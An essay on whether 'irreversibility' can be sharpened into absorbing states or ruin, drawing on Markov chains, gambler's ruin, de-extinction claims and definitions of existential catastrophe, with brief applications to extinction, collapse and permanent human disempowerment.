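# Absorbing States, Ruin and Non-Ergodicity as a Test of Irreversibility

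## The proposal and the problem it answers

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can never leave. An extinct species is in one, and so, within the game, is a gambler who has lost his whole stake and has no credit. The idea comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, where "ruin" means that a player or a firm hits zero and drops out for good. People have since applied it to arguments about how careful a society should be with its own future. Those arguments need a way to identify decisions that deserve special care because nobody can reverse them. One proposal is to treat only absorbing states as irreversible, such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people survive.

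The proposal addresses a difficulty with the word "irreversible". Nobody can undo the burning of a letter, the passing of an hour or, so far, the extinction of the dodo, but it would be odd to treat these losses alike. Taken literally, the rule "avoid the irreversible" forbids everything, including sitting still, because the time spent sitting still can't be recovered either. Since every option breaks the rule equally, the rule gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

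The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, traces this to the fact that time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that afternoon is gone. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, the oil that would have flowed in those years does not flow then, so caution also causes an irreversible loss. Whether an act seems reversible depends largely on how people describe it. "Building a highway" sounds reversible because someone can tear the highway up, but "using this land for a highway in May" does not, because the land can never be used for anything else in that May. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, which also covers public health and medicine, still found the idea poorly defined.

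Lawmakers use the word "irreversible" anyway. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states are not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss the irreversible commitments of resources that a proposed action would involve. Scientists also use the word loosely. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that used "reversible" or "irreversible" in a substantive way. About three quarters of those gave no explicit definition.

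### Earlier attempts to narrow the word

The philosopher Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term, and asks what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also involves a value judgement. The three senses differ in ordinary use. Burning the letter is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense. A doctor calls a loss of sight irreversible when no treatment will restore it, which assumes that sight is worth restoring. An economist calls spending irreversible when the spender cannot recover the money, as with a failed advertising campaign.

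Buhr and colleagues found a different split in the environmental literature. Some authors use "irreversible" in a relative sense, for a change that won't reverse on human timescales but might over longer ones. Others use it in a categorical sense, for a change that can never be reversed, and Buhr and colleagues give extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution as examples. People have cleaned up many badly polluted rivers, so the last example suggests that even the categorical sense is used loosely.

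Sunstein suggests that people who warn of irreversible harm are best understood as having one of two more useful ideas in mind. One is option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, whose 1974 essay he draws on, imagined an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing the costs and benefits. If the authority preserves the forest now, it can still allow logging later, but it cannot undo logging. So if better information is coming, it is worth paying something to wait for it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) built on this idea to develop what he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle: when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

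That is sensible advice, but a premium is only a reason for regulators to spend more on flexibility, up to a point. It does not identify a class of acts that they must avoid. Both sides of a choice also tend to have irreversible effects, so regulators often face, in Sunstein's words, "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting emissions keeps open the chance of a milder climate but sinks capital that nobody will recover, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on new lasting risks in exchange for old ones.

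Sunstein's other idea is uniqueness. When people mourn a species of tiger, they mean that they have lost something unique that no sum of money can replace. Sunstein does not claim that the species is infinitely valuable, and he says that this way of thinking does not support any particular policy.

A more practical approach is to ask how difficult or expensive reversal would be. People can replant a forest, given money and many years, but they cannot revive the victims of air pollution at any price. Sunstein suspects that irreversibility is then a matter of degree, and that it matters because it makes already serious harms worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it is too minor to need a special principle. This approach can also make the class of irreversible decisions very wide. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) counts a decision as irreversible when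 it has a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. A big financial liquidation and the release of self-propagating computer code both qualify. That breadth may suit the paper's purpose, which is to list the decisions that an AI system should not take without human authorization, but someone still has to choose how large the cost must be.

### The absorbing-state line

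The absorbing-state line replaces a sliding scale of irreversibility with a yes-or-no question. For the purpose of deciding, it counts only ruin as irreversible. Ruin means entering an absorbing state, or a group of states with no way out, in which everything reachable is bad by a stated standard. All other losses, including permanent ones, go into the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, where their permanence may make them weigh more.

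So the burnt letter and the lost hour clearly do not count as ruin. The extinct species is harder to classify, because extinction is an absorbing state for the species but not for the humans who caused it. Anyone who draws the line at ruin therefore has to say which process they mean.

This wording is a reconstruction. The nearest published statement is probably in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014). Their version of the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action, but they would invoke it only in extreme situations, when the harm is systemic and could involve "total irreversible ruin", such as the extinction of human beings or of all life. Their argument rests on how small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. They draw ruin as an absorbing barrier, and their table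 of two types of risk lists "recoverable" under ordinary risk management and "irreversible" under precaution.

Taleb and colleagues require that the harm spread through a whole system, whereas the line concerns only exits and what lies beyond the last one. They also treat precaution as decisive for ruin but still as one consideration among several for everything else. They note, for example, that there was a good precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was in. People who agree on the class of ruinous threats may still disagree about what belongs in it. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops among the threats of global ruin, which plenty of people would dispute, and treat the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

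Sunstein's 2006 article sets out two principles, one for irreversible harm and another, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, for worst cases. The absorbing-state line requires a loss to be both irreversible and catastrophic, so it excludes small permanent losses and terrible ones that people can recover from.

### A chain with three states

A small Markov chain can make the vocabulary exact. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states in steps, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. In this example the states are sound, damaged and ruined, each step lasts a year, and the probabilities are invented. The process could be a civilization, but it is easier to picture a fish stock that is healthy, badly overfished or extinct.

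| State this year | Sound next year | Damaged next year | Ruined next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Damaged | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Ruined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the stock must be in one of these states next year. A sound stock has one chance in a hundred of becoming damaged. A damaged stock has one chance in ten of recovering and one in a hundred of dying out, so in most years it stays damaged. The bottom row has zeros except in the last column, so "ruined" is an absorbing state. In symbols, if *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* in one step, then *i* is absorbing exactly when *p*(*i*, *i*) = 1.

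A state is absorbing only if every probability of leaving it is exactly zero. If one of those zeros were 0.0001 instead, the stock would probably stay ruined for thousands of years, but the state would no longer be absorbing, because a way out would exist. This requirement makes the line between reversible and irreversible sharp but hard to use, since someone has to defend the claim that a real probability is zero.

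Three more terms come out of the same table.

The recovery rate is the probability per period of getting from a damaged state back to a sound one, here 0.10.

The hazard is the probability of ruin in one period, given survival until then. It depends on the current state of the process, and is 0 for a sound stock and 0.01 for a damaged one. An act that damages a sound stock therefore raises next year's hazard from 0 to 0.01, even though it has not yet caused ruin.

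A closed set is a group of states that a process can move among but never leave, and an absorbing state is a closed set with one member. If "ruined" covers two states, such as two rival tyrannies that overthrow each other every few decades and never give way to anything else, neither is absorbing, because each one ends, but together they form a closed set. For the people living under them, this is hardly different from a single tyranny that never ends.

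The definition of ruin needs its clause about a stated standard for two reasons. First, the set of all three states in the table is also closed, since the process has nowhere else to go, but nobody would call that ruin. Second, some absorbing states are good. If doctors wiped out a disease and no sample survived, its extinction would be an absorbing state, and people would be better off.

### No return and no exit

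The most common mistake in using these terms is to confuse "we cannot go back" with "we cannot get out". The first is true of most of history. Nobody could have returned Europe to its condition before the Black Death or the arrival of the potato, but people still went on from there in many directions.

A chain that counts the years is the clearest example of the difference. It moves from 1901 to 1902, then to 1903, and so on without end, so it never returns to a state and is never absorbed in one. The fish stock is a milder example, because a recovered stock is sound again but does not consist of the same fish. In the table, recovery means reaching a good state, which need not be the old one.

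Legal language tends to treat irreversibility as the inability to return to an earlier state. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes some losses as irreparable in the sense that nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or that whatever can restore it is not enough. This definition suits courts, which often have to return a claimant to his earlier position, but it is a poor guide to whether a civilization has a future.

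Technical writing can also treat the two ideas as one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning without resets, in which a robot or other agent has to carry on from wherever its mistakes have left it. It defines absorption as entering a state from which no permitted sequence of actions leads back to the starting conditions. The definition works well enough for one of its examples, an object that has fallen to the floor beyond the robot's workspace, because the robot can neither restore the scene nor do anything more with the object. But a robot that had knocked down a partition it could not rebuild, and now did all its old tasks in a larger room, would also count as absorbed, although it had lost only the partition.

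Anyone can turn a case of no return into a case of no exit by drawing the boundary differently. In the chain of years, the process can never go back to 1901, so it can never leave the set "1902 and later", which is closed by the definition above. Showing that a set has no exit therefore proves very little without considering what the set contains. "1902 and later" contains nearly everything that anyone alive today could hope for, whereas the two rival tyrannies contain only tyranny. Anyone who claims that an outcome is ruin has to show both that there is no way out and that every state still within reach is bad, by a standard fixed before the argument starts.

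People who decide how fast to hand decisions to AI systems face this problem directly, because almost every handover changes an organization in ways it cannot fully reverse. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights and the means to replace the system. If decision-makers confuse being unable to return to an earlier state with being unable to leave the current one, they may treat every rollout as a potential catastrophe, or get so used to harmless one-way changes that they miss the one that removes their last way out.

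Applying the line to an actual decision takes these steps, in this order:

1. Test whether the outcome in question is an absorbing state or a closed set at all.
2. Apply that test to extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, which do not pass it equally easily.
3. Add up the small risks of ruin that come with repeated decisions.
4. Check whether expected values mislead. Ergodicity economics bears on this: it studies cases in which the average over many parallel gamblers differs from what one gambler gets over a long time.
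5. Choose a decision rule for situations in which ruin is possible.
6. Bring the result to decisions about deploying AI.
7. Add a second test for harm that lasts a very long time but still has an exit.

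## Testing whether an outcome is an absorbing state

Nobody can say whether an outcome is absorbing until they have said which process they mean. Four choices settle that:

1. The system, such as a game, a household, a species or a civilization.
2. The variable that matters in it, such as chips, savings, living animals or people's influence over their government.
3. The people who may act, and their means, including money, stored materials and technology.
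4. The time horizon within which a way out would still be of use.

The outcome is not absorbing if those people could do anything that, with enough luck, would bring the variable to an acceptable level before the horizon.

A gambler who has just lost his last chip illustrates how much depends on the four choices.

| System | Variable | Who can act, and how | Horizon | Way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
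| Tonight's game | Chips | The gambler, without credit | Closing time | No |
| Tonight's game | Chips | The gambler and a friend who lends him money | Closing time | Yes |
| His finances | Savings | The gambler, who has a job | Tomorrow | No, because payday is Friday |
| His finances | Savings | The gambler, who has a job | A year | Yes |
| His marriage | His wife's trust | The couple | A lifetime | Perhaps |

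Every row describes the same man at the same moment, and every verdict is correct. It would be a mistake, though, to use the first row's verdict in an argument about the fourth. The classical results on gambler's ruin assume the case in the first row, so they apply to a household or a country only if nobody can bring in a new stake from outside.

### What counts as a way out

Some exits are much better than others, and computer scientists who write software that plans sequences of actions have exact terms for the difference. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) covers actions that can have several outcomes and policies, which are rules for what to do in each state. A policy weakly reverts an action if, from every outcome, it could end in the state where the action began. It strongly reverts the action if it can end only in that state and never leads to a state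 from which it can't get back.

If the gambler borrows from a loan shark and bets again, he may win back his stake or end up with a debt he can never repay, so this is a weak reversal at best. If he instead lives on his wages and saves, and no setback would stop him from saving again, the reversal is strong.

These definitions concern returning to the starting state, whereas the absorbing-state test concerns escaping the current one. Replacing "the starting state" with "any acceptable state" adapts them to the test. An outcome is then inescapable only if no policy offers even a weak exit. This condition is so demanding that a gambler whose only hope is a loan shark is not in an absorbing state, so an outcome may count as non-absorbing only because a desperate gamble is still available.

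Whether an action is reversible also depends on the starting state. In the same paper, an action is reversible relative to a set of starting states if a suitable policy exists for every state in the set, and irreversible if none exists for any of them. Many actions are neither. Selling a house may be reversible for an owner with savings and irreversible for one without, so the claim that "selling is irreversible" has no clear meaning until we know which owners it covers.

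### Who could come to the rescue

*REVERSAL-BENCH* counts a robot as stuck when it has dropped an object out of reach, because the definition covers only the robot's own actions. If a cleaner picks the object up, the robot can carry on, so the state is absorbing for the robot alone but not for the robot and the cleaner together.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that artificial agents meant to maintain themselves and care for others should be vulnerable and mortal, as living things are. They define a terminal or absorbing state as one in which the agent's sensors, its means of acting and the policy that connects them no longer work, so nothing the agent does can get it out of that state. They call this "agent-relative" because outsiders may be able to restore parts of the system even though the agent's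 own capacity to act or recover has fallen to zero. For example, a man in cardiac arrest can do nothing for himself, but a bystander with a defibrillator might revive him.

Not counting on a rescuer whom nobody can call is sensible. But Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe terminal states as allowing no continuation within the agent's own world model, its internal picture of how things work, and that picture may be wrong. A debtor who has never heard of bankruptcy law may wrongly believe that he is finished for life. A decision should take into account the ways out that actually exist, including ones that only other people know about, provided that those people would still be there and willing to help.

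They also say that an agent's "integrity" is compromised once it is bound to enter a terminal state whatever policy it follows, which can happen while it still functions. A species whose last survivors are all male is alive, but without outside help it will die out. In Markov chain terms, "only males left" and "extinct" together form a closed set, which the species entered when the last female died. The deadline for a decision is the last date on which somebody can still avoid the terminal state, and it may come long before anything looks like ruin.

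### Extinct species and the technology of the day

Extinction is the textbook example of a state with no exit, but Colossal Biosciences disputes this. The Dallas company edits the genes of living animals to give them traits of extinct ones. Colossal's chief executive, Ben Lamm, says in Reuters' *US company announces progress toward resurrecting the extinct dodo* that bringing back the dodo shows that extinction "doesn't have to be permanent". If he is right, technology can make it possible to leave a state that almost everyone thought was absorbing.

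Colossal's best-known evidence is three pups that it presented in April 2025 as re-created dire wolves, a species that died out some 12,000 years ago. It had edited the cells of a grey wolf and cloned the result. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's specialists on wild dogs replied within two weeks in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, 2025). They pointed out that grey wolves and dire wolves differ in thousands of genes and that Colossal had edited only a handful. They concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor adequate stand-ins for them.

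National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026) reports that two more pups followed in late 2026. The five animals carry the DNA of two grey wolves, both male. One pup developed an outwardly female body but cannot reproduce. Colossal says it would ideally draw on 50 wolves for a population that breeds naturally, although some captive breeding programmes have started from 10 or 12 animals. Even if the pups count as dire wolves, they are not yet a population, and the company plans to keep them on reserves anyway.

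Colossal's other projects are further behind. The company predicts that it will produce its first mammoth in about two years, using edited skin cells from Asian elephants, according to NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026). By May 2026 the effort had produced a few dozen long-haired mice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are dodos and mammoths coming back from extinction?* (2026). Colossal had also hatched 26 chicks in an artificial eggshell, which it presented as a step towards reviving the moa, a giant bird of New Zealand. Outside scientists thought that claim was overstated. Colossal says it has filled in 95% of the dodo genome, but it has not set a hatching date.

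Even a small gap in a reconstructed genome may matter a good deal. Quanta Magazine (2022) described an attempt to reconstruct the genome of the Christmas Island rat, which should have been a fairly easy case. Nearly 5% of the genome was unrecoverable, and many of the missing genes affected immunity and smell, which a rat needs. In the same article, the biologist Beth Shapiro, now Colossal's chief science officer, said the biggest misconception about de-extinction is that it is possible.

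As of December 2026, nobody has restored an extinct species. A zoologist at the University of Otago, who chaired the working group that wrote the IUCN's guidelines on the subject, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever". His "for now" limits the claim to the means available today.

Better technology alone would not settle whether extinction is an absorbing state, because the answer also depends on what has to come back. The biologist Andrew Davinack and the biochemist Charlotte Daniels argue that a species is a continuous line of descent, which extinction ends (summarized in Nield, 2026, *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*). Even a perfect genome would be a partial snapshot of one animal. The Dutch ecologist who led an effort to breed a substitute for the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, came to a similar view. He says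 in bioGraphic's *Extinction is Still Forever* that the gene pool of millions of animals, their behaviour and their habitat mattered as much as the DNA.

Colossal aims for "functional de-extinction". The Why Evolution Is True blog post *Colossal Biosciences’ new and wonky concept of “de-extinction” won’t work* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which involves making an organism that "both resembles and is genetically similar to an extinct species". An exit from extinction is much easier to find under this definition than under one that requires restoring the original species.

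Defining the variable as either an unbroken line of descent or a resemblance nearly decides in advance whether extinction is an absorbing state. No technology can mend a complete break in descent, because the past cannot be changed. If resemblance is the test, an animal with a white coat and a large jaw comes close to passing. A more useful variable for most decisions lies somewhere between the two, perhaps a self-sustaining population that does in the wild roughly what the old one did. By that measure, extinction has no exit yet, but it might have one later.

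Davinack and Daniels do not rule out de-extinction, but they think preserved cells or embryos offer a better route because they keep more biological continuity. Scientists tried this in 2003 with the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat. The clone did not survive, but it had a stronger claim to its species' name than the wolves do to theirs. The attempt was possible only because somebody had stored cells beforehand. People who cannot avoid the risk of a loss may therefore still be able to prepare a way to reverse it.

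Believing in a doubtful exit can also do harm. The Canid Specialist Group warned that talk of reversing extinction could make protecting the remaining species seem less urgent. Overlooking a real exit has a downside too, since it makes people too careful, but wrongly expecting one may lead them into a state they cannot leave.

### When "no path" means probability zero

Hardly any real situation meets the strict requirement of a zero chance of leaving. Suppose that people under a tyranny have one chance in 10,000 each year of ending it. If this yearly chance *p* stays constant, the expected wait is 1/*p*, or 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. The chance of getting out within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, which gives the following figures.

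| Chance of escape per year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000,000 years |

By the definition, all three rows describe escapable states. For anyone born into the second or third, that is no comfort.

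Observation alone cannot show that the chance of leaving a state is zero. If regimes of one kind had lasted a combined 300 years without one falling, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of a fall was below about 1%. At 1% a year, the expected wait for a fall is only a century. A claim that the chance is zero therefore needs an argument about mechanism, for example that nobody is left to act or that the last copy of the necessary information is gone.

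The chance of escape may also change over time. Suppose a regime has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in its first year, and that chance halves every year as the rulers consolidate power. The chance never reaches zero, so the state is never strictly absorbing, yet the total chance that the regime ever falls is just under 2%. Technology can instead raise the chance of escape over time, as Colossal hopes to show by bringing back the dodo.

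Engineers face the same problem and usually settle for a cut-off. *Learning to Undo* (2025) scores a move 1 if the system returns to its earlier state within a fixed number of steps, and 0 otherwise. The running average of these scores estimates the chance of returning in time, so a return that always comes one step late counts as no return. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead sets two probability thresholds. A move is reversible if its chance of leading to a recoverable state is at or above the upper threshold, irreversible if that chance is at or below the lower one, and neither if it falls between them.

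Under a workable test that uses both ideas, an outcome is absorbing for practical purposes if even the best available policy has less than a stated chance, say 5%, of reaching an acceptable state before the horizon. At a 5% threshold, the tyranny in the middle row is absorbing over a century but not over a millennium.

Someone has to choose those two numbers, and a longer horizon makes the test more lenient because it allows more time for an escape. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential studies of climate tipping points separate a "political" horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The ethical horizon is therefore the more lenient one, although one would expect it to be more cautious. Over 10,000 years, the tyranny would count as escapable, even though its subjects would probably live under it for most of that time. The test doesn't measure what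 happens to people before they escape, so terrible states with a slow exit need separate treatment.

The blurred edge fits Christov-Moore and colleagues' view that irreversibility comes in degrees, in proportion to the time and energy needed to undo a change. Reassembling a broken jar, for example, takes far more of both than putting the lid back on an intact one. They place the terminal state at the far end of this scale and call it "infinite irreversibility", but they define it as a threshold beyond which no "reasonable" amount of time or energy would bring the agent back. This is a weaker claim, because an unreasonable amount can still be finite, as the tyranny's 10,000-year wait is.

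If they are right that absorption is the limit of a scale, anyone who treats the limit as a special case has to explain why the states just short of it deserve such different treatment. Neither the definition alone nor the term "non-ergodic" supplies a reason. They call environments with such traps non-ergodic in the looser sense that a process cannot get to some states from others, which does not by itself establish the gap between averages that ergodicity economics studies.

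### Closed sets that nobody would call ruin

Even with a sensible tolerance, few real outcomes are single states, and most are sets of states. The last known passenger pigeon died in Cincinnati in 1914. Since then people have landed on the Moon and built the internet, so the world has passed through many different states, all of them without passenger pigeons. The set of such states is closed because nobody can leave it with present technology.

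Closure alone therefore brings back the problem that Sunstein found in the word "irreversible": it covers every permanent loss, however small.

One might try to fix this without judging value, by counting a closed set as ruin only when it is small. Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a way to do so by considering how narrow the range of futures has become, as well as the degree of irreversibility. They measure an agent's "empowerment", roughly how much its actions can influence what happens next, which is zero in a terminal state. The death of the last human would end humanity's options, which the death of the last pigeon hardly narrowed.

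This gets those two cases right but fails in others. The two rival tyrannies might differ in religion, language, borders and technology, and their world could have a huge variety of futures, all of them miserable. An island community, on the other hand, might settle permanently into one way of life that suits everyone who lives there. Its range of futures would be narrow, and few people would call that ruin. A narrow range is a warning sign because it leaves fewer chances for something good to turn up, but we still have to judge whether the remaining futures are good.

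### The need for a standard of value

The definition of ruin therefore needs a stated standard. Let *R* be the set of states the system can still reach, *v*(*x*) the value of a state *x*, and *v\** the lowest acceptable value. The outcome is ruin if *v*(*x*) < *v\** for every *x* in *R*. The set *R* depends on facts about the system and on the choice of actors, means and horizon. The structure of the process determines neither *v* nor *v\**.

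Which outcomes count as ruin depends on *v\**. If it is so low that any world with living people in it is acceptable, then permanent tyranny is not ruin. If it is as high as the value of the best future that was ever open, then every permanent loss of something irreplaceable is ruin. Someone who thinks the best world with passenger pigeons was slightly better than any world without them would have to say that ruin came in 1914, when the last one died. Choosing *v\** therefore brings back the sliding scale that the absorbing-state line was supposed to replace.

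The word "every" also makes the test too strict. An outcome fails the test if the system has even a tiny probability of reaching one good state, so the tolerance for small probabilities has to apply here as well.

People will also disagree about *v*. When a court winds up a company, the shareholders may lose everything while the creditors get paid, so the two groups may value the same closed set differently. Conservationists also disagree about what they want to save. Davinack and Daniels list restoring a lineage, recovering genes, reconstructing traits and filling an ecological role as separate aims, each with its own criteria of success. Buhr and colleagues found that environmental scientists, too, use "irreversible" both descriptively and normatively. A test of ruin also combines description with a value judgement, and it is better to acknowledge this than to leave the judgement implicit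 in a technical term.

### What is left of "principled"

The absorbing-state line depends partly on human choices. Probability theory supplies the definition of a closed set, but people have to choose the system, the horizon, the tolerance and the standard of badness.

The test can still be principled in a more modest way, because once people have fixed those choices, whether an exit exists is a factual question. A conservationist and a property developer may disagree about what an extinct pigeon is worth and still agree that nobody can produce one this decade. Claims of ruin are also easier to challenge than claims that something would be "very costly to reverse", because a critic needs only one workable route to an acceptable state, whereas people can argue about the size of a cost indefinitely.

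The value judgement is also a rough one. People only have to decide whether the best future still open is good enough, not rank all possible futures. Those who could never agree on a ranking might agree that a permanent worldwide tyranny is not good enough. They are less likely to agree about borderline cases, such as a comfortable world in which people no longer decide anything important. In those cases, the test mainly helps them see where they disagree.

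The distinction between absorbing and non-absorbing states is principled to the extent that people set the standard in advance and apply it to every option in the same way. If they adjust the standard afterwards to suit a conclusion, the mathematical terms make that conclusion sound authoritative without supporting it.

### A checklist

1. Name the system, the variable, the people who may act, their means and the time horizon.
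2. Fix the lowest acceptable state and the smallest chance of escape that counts, before looking at the outcome.
3. List the ways out, including outside help, stored materials and technology still under development. Give each one a probability and a date.
4. Call the outcome ruin only if no route offers that chance of reaching an acceptable state within the horizon.
5. Find the last date on which someone could still use an exit.
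6. Put the alternatives through the same steps, including the option of doing nothing.
7. Vary the horizon, the tolerance and the standard a little. If the verdict flips, report both verdicts and the choice that separates them.

Switching to a different system partway through an argument is a common sign of a mistake, as when someone shows that a species cannot recover and then writes as if the same were true of humanity. The opposite error is to claim that recovery is possible by redefining it, for example by calling a modified grey wolf a dire wolf. It also helps to check whether the people expected to carry out the recovery would survive the disaster, since a seed bank is of little use if nobody is left to plant the seeds.

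A lack of change is weak evidence that a state is absorbing. *REVERSAL-BENCH* criticizes software that learns to judge reversibility by guessing whether a sequence of events runs forwards or backwards. Once an object has come to rest on the floor, each moment looks like the one before, so the software cannot tell whether the object is stuck there permanently or just resting. The paper proposes simulating whether the robot can return to the earlier state. Similarly, a government may have gone unchanged for fifty years because its citizens cannot replace it or because they are content with it. The only way to find out is to look for ways they could replace it.

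## Applying the test to extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment

People who write about humanity's future often group the worst outcomes under the name "existential catastrophe". Nick Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth either with dying out too early or with a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

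The second half of Bostrom's definition explicitly requires permanence. A dark age that lasted a thousand years and then ended would not qualify, however many people suffered in it. He doesn't describe extinction as permanent, presumably because he takes this for granted. Ord doesn't use the word in his definition, but he relies on the idea through "potential", by which he means the futures still open to humanity. If survivors can rebuild, those futures are still open. Ord allows for cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains, so his definition is closer to the workable test, which tolerates small probabilities, than to a strictly absorbing state.

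In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, the probability-weighted average of the value of possible futures. Suppose a war cuts the chance of a good future from 80% to 10%. Most of the expected value is lost, but the world has not entered an absorbing state because the good future can still be reached. Under the absorbing-state test, the war therefore counts as a large increase in the risk of ruin rather than as ruin.

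### Three endpoints and how their risks add up

Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential catastrophe into three endpoints. Extinction means no humans remain. Irreversible collapse means humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, although people may survive. Permanent disempowerment can happen even to a large, rich population. The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a disaster that wrecks the world's institutions could leave civilization intact, and people could survive a disaster that ends civilization.

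They then split the total risk into two branches. Let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints, given that a civilization-scale catastrophe has happened. Then:

*P*(existential outcome) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Sienicki and Sienicki write about catastrophes that involve AI, but the sum holds for any cause. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 2%, *Q* is 90%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is 0.5%. The total is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.005, or 0.7%. With these invented figures, most of the risk comes from disempowerment without a catastrophe, which anyone who counted only catastrophes would miss.

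*Q* does not measure safety, though it is easy to misread that way. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, of which 20 suffer a catastrophe and 18 of those recover, so *Q* is 90%. A new policy prevents 12 of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the two unrecoverable ones. Seven catastrophes remain, six of them recoverable, so *Q* falls to 86% even though the number of worlds that never recover halves from two to one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the whole product rather than *Q* alone.

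### Extinction

Human extinction is the strongest candidate for an absorbing state because it removes the people who would have to reverse it. Colossal's attempts to bring back other species depend on living scientists with working laboratories, and after human extinction nobody would be left to attempt the same for us.

Extinction may become unavoidable before the last death, as with the species whose last survivors are all male. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of reproductive viability from extinction, because whether that loss leads to extinction depends on biology, on which technology survives and on what people can still do with it.

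One conceivable exit from extinction requires no living humans. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make it possible to preserve entire human minds as software. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A machine civilization that outlived us and kept such records, or our genomes, might be able to recreate people. But it would also have to choose to, and no humans would be left to ask it. Relying on this would be reckless, so extinction is, for practical purposes, an absorbing state for humanity.

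If a disease killed every human but spared other species, someone whose chosen variable is the survival of complex life would not classify it as ruin, because many acceptable states would remain within reach. An asteroid that killed everything larger than a microbe would be far worse by that standard. People who value other life therefore have to distinguish between causes of human extinction that are equally final for someone who cares only about humans.

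They still have a reason to want humans to survive. The expanding Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a technologically sophisticated institution could avoid destruction by spreading into space. Without humans, some other species or machine would have to carry life elsewhere. If none ever appeared, the rest of life would also be in a closed set that ends in extinction, though only after an enormous amount of time.

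Human extinction is less clearly ruin for someone who values minds of any kind. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include our descendants or machines. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who counts successors would have to say what makes them a continuation of humanity, and might have to revise the classification. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions the more radical possibility that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Someone who values such successors cannot call a world without humans ruin before knowing who lives in it. If machines replaced us, the answer might depend on whether they were conscious and thriving, and there is no agreed test for consciousness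 in machines.

### Collapse with survivors

Past societies have recovered from terrible losses, sometimes quickly. Hiroshima regained its earlier population within about a decade of the atomic bomb. Europe took about two centuries to do so after the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of its people. The city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population and identified 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. A downturn was a period in which the index fell significantly below its expected growth. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. In 86% of cases the index was still below its starting level when the downturn ended,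 often because another downturn interrupted the recovery, but in about 40% it had regained at least 90% of that level.

These figures suggest that populations usually recover at least partly. They also suggest that experience helps, since regions with more frequent downturns tended to have shallower ones and to recover better. A global industrial civilization has had no such experience. All the downturns were also regional, so people elsewhere could resettle the land or trade with the survivors. No known collapse has killed more than about a fifth of the world's population, so history offers little evidence about one that kills most of it.

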